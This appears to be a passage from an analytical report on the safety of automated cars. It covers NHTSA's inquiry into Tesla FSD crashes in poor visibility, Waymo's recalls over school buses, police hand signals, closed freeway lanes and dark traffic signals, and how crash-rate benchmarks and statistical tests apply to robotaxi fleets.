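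The car's sensing changed in these cases. Other drivers may also have behaved differently, as the simulator studies of fog suggest, but NHTSA doesn't discuss this in its summaries.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, it might only have warned the driver earlier, which would not necessarily have prevented the crash. The count of nine is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

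### Where the Tesla inquiry stands

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to engineering analysis EA26002. The vehicle count grew at least partly because NHTSA added newer model years. The agency is concerned about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's detection system, and is examining six more recent incidents. When it upgraded the inquiry, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

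The agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear, which leaves out rain that the wipers can remove and darkness that the headlights can overcome. Several of the requests would help to measure a distribution shift in sensing:

- how many of the training, validation and test examples for the detection software show conditions like those in the crashes, such as fog, glare and airborne dust
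- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert

NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real problems. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

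False alarms are worth reducing because drivers learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, and needless braking can cause a rear-end crash. But they may be less dangerous than missed detections. On the day it sent these requests, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). It is not publicly known whether Tesla accepted more missed detections in order to brake less often, but if it did, that may have been a poor trade.

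NHTSA also wants the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". In *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Electrek infers that the document shows radar catching what cameras miss. That is plausible, but Electrek has not seen the document, and its title is weak evidence of what it contains. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek's editor that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone. He argued that no such radar existed at the time and that the available kind added noise, which made the system less safe.

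Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and the company does not appear to have published them. It may ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential. When the agency upgraded the inquiry in March, Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

The inquiry still seems to be open in December 2026, with no recall. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), the most recent account, describes the investigation as ongoing, but it is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated article on a Chinese finance site. It also reports that Tesla's V15 software, released in November, adjusts FSD's speed control for bad weather. Slowing down helps in fog because it shortens the stopping distance, but the car first has to recognise the fog.

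### Stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends an arm with a stop sign to let children on or off. In autumn 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed in front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and then along its left side past the extended stop arm. The agency opened an investigation in October.

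Waymo found a cause in its own software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains it as follows:

1. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.
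3. With the new predictions, a car that was waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to clear the path, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

A company can cause a distribution shift inside the car by improving its predictor. In this case, traffic and the law stayed the same, but one part of the software began sending different predictions to another part, whose developers had presumably tested it with the old ones.

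This Waymo recall is the only one whose filing lists prediction as part of the cause. The cars gave the wrong priority to two goals, staying stopped and keeping out of the way. Waymo does not report that they misjudged where anyone would be or came too close to anyone, so this was not a failed safety margin.

Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related citations. It pointed out that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a bus hides the children in front of it from both human and automated drivers. The duty to stop protects these children, since a car could keep a full margin from every child it can see and still hit one who steps out.

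### Police hand signals and closed freeway lanes

Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026. One concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a robotaxi followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the update by 6 November.

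At that junction, the officer's signals replaced the ordinary rules, and then the car lost sight of the officer. A human driver told to wait keeps waiting when a van passes in front of the officer. The car apparently did not, which suggests a problem with remembering an instruction rather than forecasting a path.

The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo had already tried to fix. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis that could fail to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, after incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company also temporarily restricted where the vehicles could drive.

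In the autumn, robotaxis again entered closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, a robotaxi tried to overtake police on the shoulder while they were driving slowly across a highway to hold traffic back. California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an imminent hazard to workers in construction zones. Waymo soon stopped using freeways nationwide.

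Waymo says that the circumstances were unusual and that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. In most of them, the road layout had changed. In the police roadblock, other people's behaviour had changed too. Cars moving slowly side by side are normally a sign of congestion, but here they were a signal not to pass.

Failures in a fleet are not independent, as the three incidents on 9 November illustrate. Before that day, Waymo had recorded about one incident every four or five days. Every car runs similar software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too. A statistical guarantee that treats each encounter as independent would understate the chance of several failures in one place on one day.

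### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said in a blog post that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go. The power cut caused so many of these requests at once that some answers came late, and the cars waited. Waymo had introduced the checks when its fleet was smaller. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

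Delays grow long when cars send requests even slightly faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose the workers can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait five minutes for an answer. At 19 requests a minute, hardly any cars would wait.

The rules at each junction had changed, and other people's behaviour probably had too, since drivers at a dark signal have to negotiate who goes first. In its explanation, Waymo discussed the confirmation requests but not whether its forecasts got worse. The cars' caution also created a risk, because a robotaxi stopped in a junction can delay fire engines and ambulances.

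### What the records leave out about margins

An investigator would need to know how large a calibrated margin was, which data the company used to set it, what the car predicted and where the road user went to show that the margin had failed. None of the public filings contains this information, and they don't establish that Tesla or Waymo uses a calibrated margin.

The incident most relevant to safety distance occurred in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. NHTSA reports that the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. The street differed from an ordinary one in density, visibility and how people moved, and such differences can make old calibration data misleading. But if the SUV hid the child until the last moment,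 the car had no forecast of the child's path that could have been wrong. In that case, a lower speed or more room beside the parked cars would have helped, but a margin computed only from forecast errors for visible pedestrians would not have provided either.

Forecast errors could still be common in these fleets. If a pedestrian walks outside the region the car predicted and the car brakes in time, there may be nothing to report. Defect files therefore over-represent failures with visible results, such as a crash, a traffic citation or a car in a construction zone.

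### Operational limits, fallback stops and updates

As an interim remedy for the closed lanes, Waymo removed freeways from its operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars may drive. Rivers compares this with a recall earlier in 2026 over flooded roads, in which Waymo also restricted its cars until it had a better solution. Such a limit takes effect at once and works even if nobody understands the cause. It keeps the car out of the new conditions, so the company doesn't have to measure the distribution shift or choose a radius for a robust margin.

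Limiting where or when a car can drive reduces service, and a limit helps only if the car can detect when it applies. Software can reliably enforce limits on freeways or during school hours because it can check a map or a calendar. But fog, a power cut or a police roadblock can appear in the middle of a trip, and the car then has to recognise the condition itself. The cars in the Tesla crashes failed to do this.

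Tesla advertises FSD as having few operating limits. One of the posts that NHTSA asks it to justify says FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions".

A car in conditions it can't handle needs a fallback. With FSD, the fallback is the driver, who needs an early warning. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel and is supposed to manage failures by coming to a safe stop on its own. Stopping is the correct response behind a school bus and is usually acceptable on a quiet street. It is dangerous in a freeway lane, and it causes new problems when many cars do it at once, as in San Francisco. A robotaxi can also ask a remote worker for help, which is a milder fallback, but a change that affects the whole city can overload the workers, and they can give wrong answers.

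Of these remedies, only a software update can remove the cause. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update all of them within days. Its first known school-bus incident of this kind was on 22 September 2025. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a special update and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the incident. NHTSA estimated that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, which comes to roughly 16 million miles over those eight weeks.

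An update can also introduce a new defect, as the 20 August release did, or cause an interaction-driven shift by changing how the car moves.

### What the school-bus case shows about verifying a fix

On 5 December 2025, Waymo announced the school-bus recall and said it believed its updates had meaningfully improved performance, according to Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas school authorities to suspend service.

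By then, the whole fleet had been running the new software for at most 13 school days, and ruling out rare failures takes much longer. Suppose, for illustration, that cars had wrongly passed one in every 500 stopped buses before the fix. To be 95 percent confident that the rate had dropped below one in 5,000, Waymo would need about 15,000 encounters with stopped buses without a violation.

The Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school.

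A later incident shows how a fix can address its target and still leave the problem unsolved. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a road with two through lanes each way. It sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

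As far as the account shows, the car stopped, was uncertain about the signals and received a wrong answer, which is a different failure from the one the recall had corrected, misjudging whether the car was in the bus's way. Replaying the autumn incidents with the new software would not have caught this, even if the software had handled every one correctly. Waymo therefore needed to check whether its cars stay stopped for school buses, as well as whether it had fixed the cause it had found.

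Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the worker replied. Illegal passing is evidently common on that road, so a system that learned only from recorded driving there could learn to pass buses illegally too. It also complicates any standard based on human drivers, because a company's cars could pass buses illegally less often than people do and still break the law regularly. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses improperly before it decided on the recall.

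In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query. The agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), gives a count of 2,895 vehicles, as does Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not concluded that the fix failed.

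"Most" is hard to interpret without the dates of the incidents, and NHTSA treats the total number as confidential. The first known incident came eight weeks before the end of the installation. If the later incidents all happened by the end of February, they fell within about 12 school weeks, and a majority after the fix would mean that the weekly rate had dropped by less than a third. If they were spread over the school weeks up to November 2026, about 36 in all, the rate could have dropped by three quarters and most incidents would still have come after the fix. Both figures assume a fleet of constant size. If the fleet grew, the improvement per car was larger.

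Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not check this. Citations are also an incomplete measure, because a camera or police officer has to record the violation and someone has to pursue it. Waymo's first known incident did not lead to a citation. The period since March also includes the summer break, when few school buses run.

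The published counts can't settle the matter either, because they mix citations with violations and cover different periods. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect by mid-November 2025. The Austin district counted 23 violations by January, and Reuters reported 19 there, while NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from the same district. A better test would divide total violations by the number of stopped buses the cars met, separately for each software version. Waymo's cars should be able to supply the bus count, and cameras on the buses provide an independent check on the violation count.

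A temporary operational limit can protect children until such a test has enough encounters. Waymo stopped driving on freeways while it worked on a remedy, but it kept driving around schools and relied on the update.

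## What crash statistics can show about changed conditions

A crash rate divides crashes by miles driven, so it accounts for the driving that went well, which defect files leave out. It doesn't measure the safety margin alone, because it also depends on braking, replanning and what other people do. But if a fleet's crash rate worsens relative to that of human drivers when the fleet enters a new city or drives more at night, the new conditions are a likely cause.

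### Waymo's crash rates by city

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The latest results, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, cover every crash that injured anyone, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault. Waymo compares these crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Area | Miles driven | Waymo injury crashes per million miles (95% range) | Human benchmark | Difference |
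|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |

The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark. A large error could come from the adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo raises the benchmark because US estimates suggest that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall difference would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

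Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate, a reduction of 95 percent. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent.

Waymo's crash rate was about 50 percent higher in Los Angeles than in Phoenix, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty. Human drivers' rate was also higher in Los Angeles, by 28 percent. Crash rates alone can't show whether Waymo's cars faced harder streets or more careless drivers there, or handled the city less well.

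Front-to-rear collisions made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and showed the smallest improvement, at 48 percent. If people follow automated cars more closely, as several traffic studies suggest, the effect should appear in these collisions.

### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled the reporting problem differently, by counting only the crashes in companies' reports that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent range of 60 to 75 percent.

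Other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40 percent less often than they did human-driven cars, but the result is based on 13 crashes and its uncertainty range just includes no difference. It provides no evidence that closer following has led to extra crashes.

The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 percent higher in Austin, based on two crashes.

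Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 2 (3 percent) happened on wet roads, compared with 5 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo had 41 percent of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. These percentages can't be used to calculate the risk of a crash in either condition, because nobody has published how many miles Waymo or human drivers covered in each. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants to injure, which makes Waymo's injury rates look somewhat better than its driving alone would.

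These results can't be extended to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless fleets in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo crashed less often than the human drivers, while Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless service in October 2023, crashed significantly more often. Most other operators don't publish the mileage needed for such a comparison.

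### Why the human benchmark has to move with the fleet

Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles on quiet streets and 6 on busy ones, and drive equally far on each. Their average is 4. A robotaxi fleet has the same crash rate as human drivers on each kind of street but does 90 percent of its driving on quiet ones. Its average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, which is 40 percent lower than the human average even though the fleet is no safer on either kind of street.

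If the company then moves downtown and does 80 percent of its driving on busy streets, its rate more than doubles, to 5.2. The fleet now looks 30 percent more dangerous than human drivers, although the cars drive as they did before. This is a covariate shift, and comparing the fleet with a fixed human average would make it look like a change in how well the cars drive.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, work by Waymo researchers, correct for this by weighting human crash rates by the fleet's own mileage:

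adjusted benchmark = Σ (fleet miles in area s × human crash rate in area s) / total fleet miles

In the example, this gives 2.4 before the move and 5.2 after it, correctly showing no difference from human drivers in either case. Chen and colleagues divided three counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and applied the formula to 21.9 million Waymo miles. The table shows how far the adjusted benchmark is above or below the plain county average.

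| Area | All police-reported crashes | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with a serious injury or death | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | +38% | +38% | +47% | +10% |
| Phoenix | +14% | +19% | +20% | +16% |
| Los Angeles | +21% | +34% | −1% | −7% |

The differences for fatal crashes, and the one for serious injuries in Los Angeles, are small enough to be due to chance.

Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and the adjusted benchmark was below the county average. The benchmark rose above the average as the service spread to the busier northeast of the city. A study that used the county average throughout would have overstated Waymo's safety at first and understated it later.

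Whether a fleet looks safer than human drivers can depend on the choice of human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the human rate at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's figure is adjusted for unreported crashes and for location. The IIHS figure has neither adjustment and covers the wider urban area, where streets are presumably quieter on average. Waymo's own crash rate is lower than both benchmarks, by 76 and 90 percent, but a fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have more than twice the human rate by the IIHS benchmark and less than half by Waymo's.

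Crash rates also vary with the time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, also from Waymo, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, combined crash records with hourly traffic counts. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crashed 2 to 6 times as often per mile as they did on average. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), the share of driving done in those hours is four times as high for its cars as for people. Matching the human benchmark to the place, day and hour of Waymo's driving raised it by 41 to 71 percent. Against that benchmark, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles, with a range of 77 to 88 percent, and significantly fewer in every time window.

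This is fairly good evidence that Waymo's advantage over human drivers holds at night, but many of the people driving then are drunk or tired. A large advantage over them doesn't show that the cars drive as well in the dark as in daylight.

Chen and colleagues could not make the same correction for severe weather, because there are no data on how far people drive in it. Waymo also suspends driving when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeds certain thresholds, so its record can't show how the cars would perform in the worst conditions.

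### Dusk, dawn and turns

The best-known finding of higher risk in particular conditions comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They matched each of 548 crashes of automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or a similar nearby location, on the same type of road, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. They then estimated which features distinguished the automated crashes.

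Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated cars crash more often than human drivers at dawn or dusk and when turning. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95 percent range 2.55 to 10.79), 1.99 for turning (1.42 to 2.78) and 0.34 for rain. They suggest that changing light interferes with the sensors and that turns at junctions require more awareness than the systems have.

The design doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares crashes only with other crashes. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers have 5 crashes at dusk and 95 at other times, while automated cars have 5 at dusk and 19 at other times. The odds ratio for dusk is (5/19)/(5/95) = 5, even though both crash equally often at dusk, because the automated cars crash less at other times. Abdel-Aty and Ding call the number of crashes per distance travelled "crucial" in their supplement.

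Reporting rules also differ. Companies had to report even slight contact, while Chen and colleagues note that California's police database, the source of the human crashes, has to include only crashes with injuries. If automated cars often scrape something while turning at low speed, the data include those scrapes but leave out most similar ones by human drivers.

The result for dusk is also fragile. In the full data, which include driver-assistance systems, dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of automated crashes (3.5 percent) than of human ones (4.9 percent), the opposite of the matched result. Since the crashes were already matched by time of day, the remaining difference in lighting may depend on the season, or on whether the person filling in the form called it dusk.

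Later evidence on turns points the other way, at least for driverless cars. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Jang cautions that the two studies are not directly comparable. This one also compares only the mix of crash types.

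Rates per mile are more convincing. Teoh and colleagues found 61 percent fewer side-impact and angle crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. Both categories include crashes that don't involve turning, but such low numbers would be hard to explain if the risk in turns were doubled.

The effect of dusk on crash risk is still unclear, because Teoh and colleagues counted dawn and dusk as daylight, and the four-hour windows in the Waymo study mix twilight with other light.

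### How many miles a proof for fog would take

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. The argument takes three steps:

1. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−rm).
2. To be 95 percent confident that the fleet's rate is below r, this chance must be at most 5 percent, so m must be at least ln 20/r, or about 3/r.
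3. With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, m is about 275 million miles.

The cars must cover that distance without a death. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives a 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the distance required with no deaths to 250 million miles.

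Waymo's total is now in this range, but the company says it still hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test of deaths in the areas where it drives. A national rate would be a poor benchmark anyway, since Waymo's research found that drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston.

If fog makes up 1 percent of driving, a fleet must drive 27.5 billion miles to collect 275 million in fog. Waymo drove about 144 million miles in the nine months to June 2026, and at that pace it would need roughly 140 years. Fewer miles would be needed if people die more often per mile in fog, because the fleet would then be compared with a higher death rate.

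Injury crashes are frequent enough for a much faster test. If 1 percent of Waymo's miles so far had been in fog, human drivers at the average benchmark rate would have had about ten injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo had four or fewer, that would show with 95 percent confidence that its rate in fog was below that average. The fleet may therefore have driven far enough already, but the test still lacks a published count of Waymo's miles and crashes in fog and an estimate of how often people crash per mile in the same fog.

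### Near misses as a faster signal

Hard braking, a very short time-to-collision and a pedestrian outside the predicted region are all far more common than crashes, so a company could detect a change in their rates across its fleet within days. Suppose a margin is expected to fail in one encounter in 1,000 but fails in two in fog. After 20,000 encounters in fog, the company would see about 40 failures instead of 20, a clear difference if the encounters are independent.

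A near-miss measure is useful only if it rises and falls with crashes, and it may not always do so. Even minor crashes are an imperfect guide to serious ones. In the reports that Teoh and colleagues read, reversing accounted for 13 percent of all automated crashes but 4 percent of those serious enough to report to the police. For side-on collisions, the shares were 5 and 16 percent. A company that tried to reduce its total number of crashes could therefore focus on reversing and neglect side-on collisions, which are more often serious.

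The rate of hard braking is also an ambiguous measure of safety. During the 2020 lockdowns, US commercial vehicles braked hard less often even though they sped more. A robotaxi may brake hard often because it is cautious and detects hazards early, or rarely because it misses them.

He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, looked for conditions associated with emergency braking by driverless taxis in China. They also studied crash severity, but used reports from California, so the data can't show whether the taxis that braked most were also the most likely to crash.

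Fog makes the problem worse, because a car records a near miss only if it detects the other road user. In some of the Tesla crashes in poor visibility, the system never detected the vehicle ahead, so its log could have shown few or no near misses before the crash. An independent sensor, such as a roadside radar, would catch the near misses that the car doesn't detect. A company would also have to check that near misses are related to crashes in the same way in fog as in clear weather, which requires data from some crashes in fog.

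### The dispute over Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla has used crash statistics to claim that FSD is much safer than human driving. Its finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer", and Elon Musk displayed a chart claiming 85 percent fewer crashes. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), draws largely on a Reuters investigation and lists four problems:

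- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category that includes many milder crashes.
- It compared its cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was active within the last five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
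- Its crash counts depend on data sent by the cars, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends them.

The mismatch in outcomes alone could have a large effect. If airbags deployed in half of all tow-away crashes, a car of average safety would appear to crash half as often as the average car. The five-second limit matters most when a driver takes over from a failing system and crashes ten seconds later, because Tesla would not count that crash against FSD.

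All four choices tend to make FSD look safer, but they don't show that it is more dangerous than human driving. The letter presents only the critics' case. A better comparison would count airbag crashes for both FSD and human driving, in cars of similar age on the same types of road.

Even then, the result would measure FSD and its supervising driver together. Drivers can also switch FSD off when fog comes in, so some of the hardest miles would count as human driving. A low crash rate for FSD would then partly reflect drivers' judgement about when not to use it.

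The senators want NHTSA to make companies disclose miles driven, road types and operating conditions, and to report events such as traffic violations and sudden stops. NHTSA's current reporting system does not require mileage, and the agency describes it as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing safety records. If companies reported their mileage by weather condition, researchers could calculate a fleet's crash rate in fog. To compare that rate with human driving, they would still need to measure how far people drive in fog.
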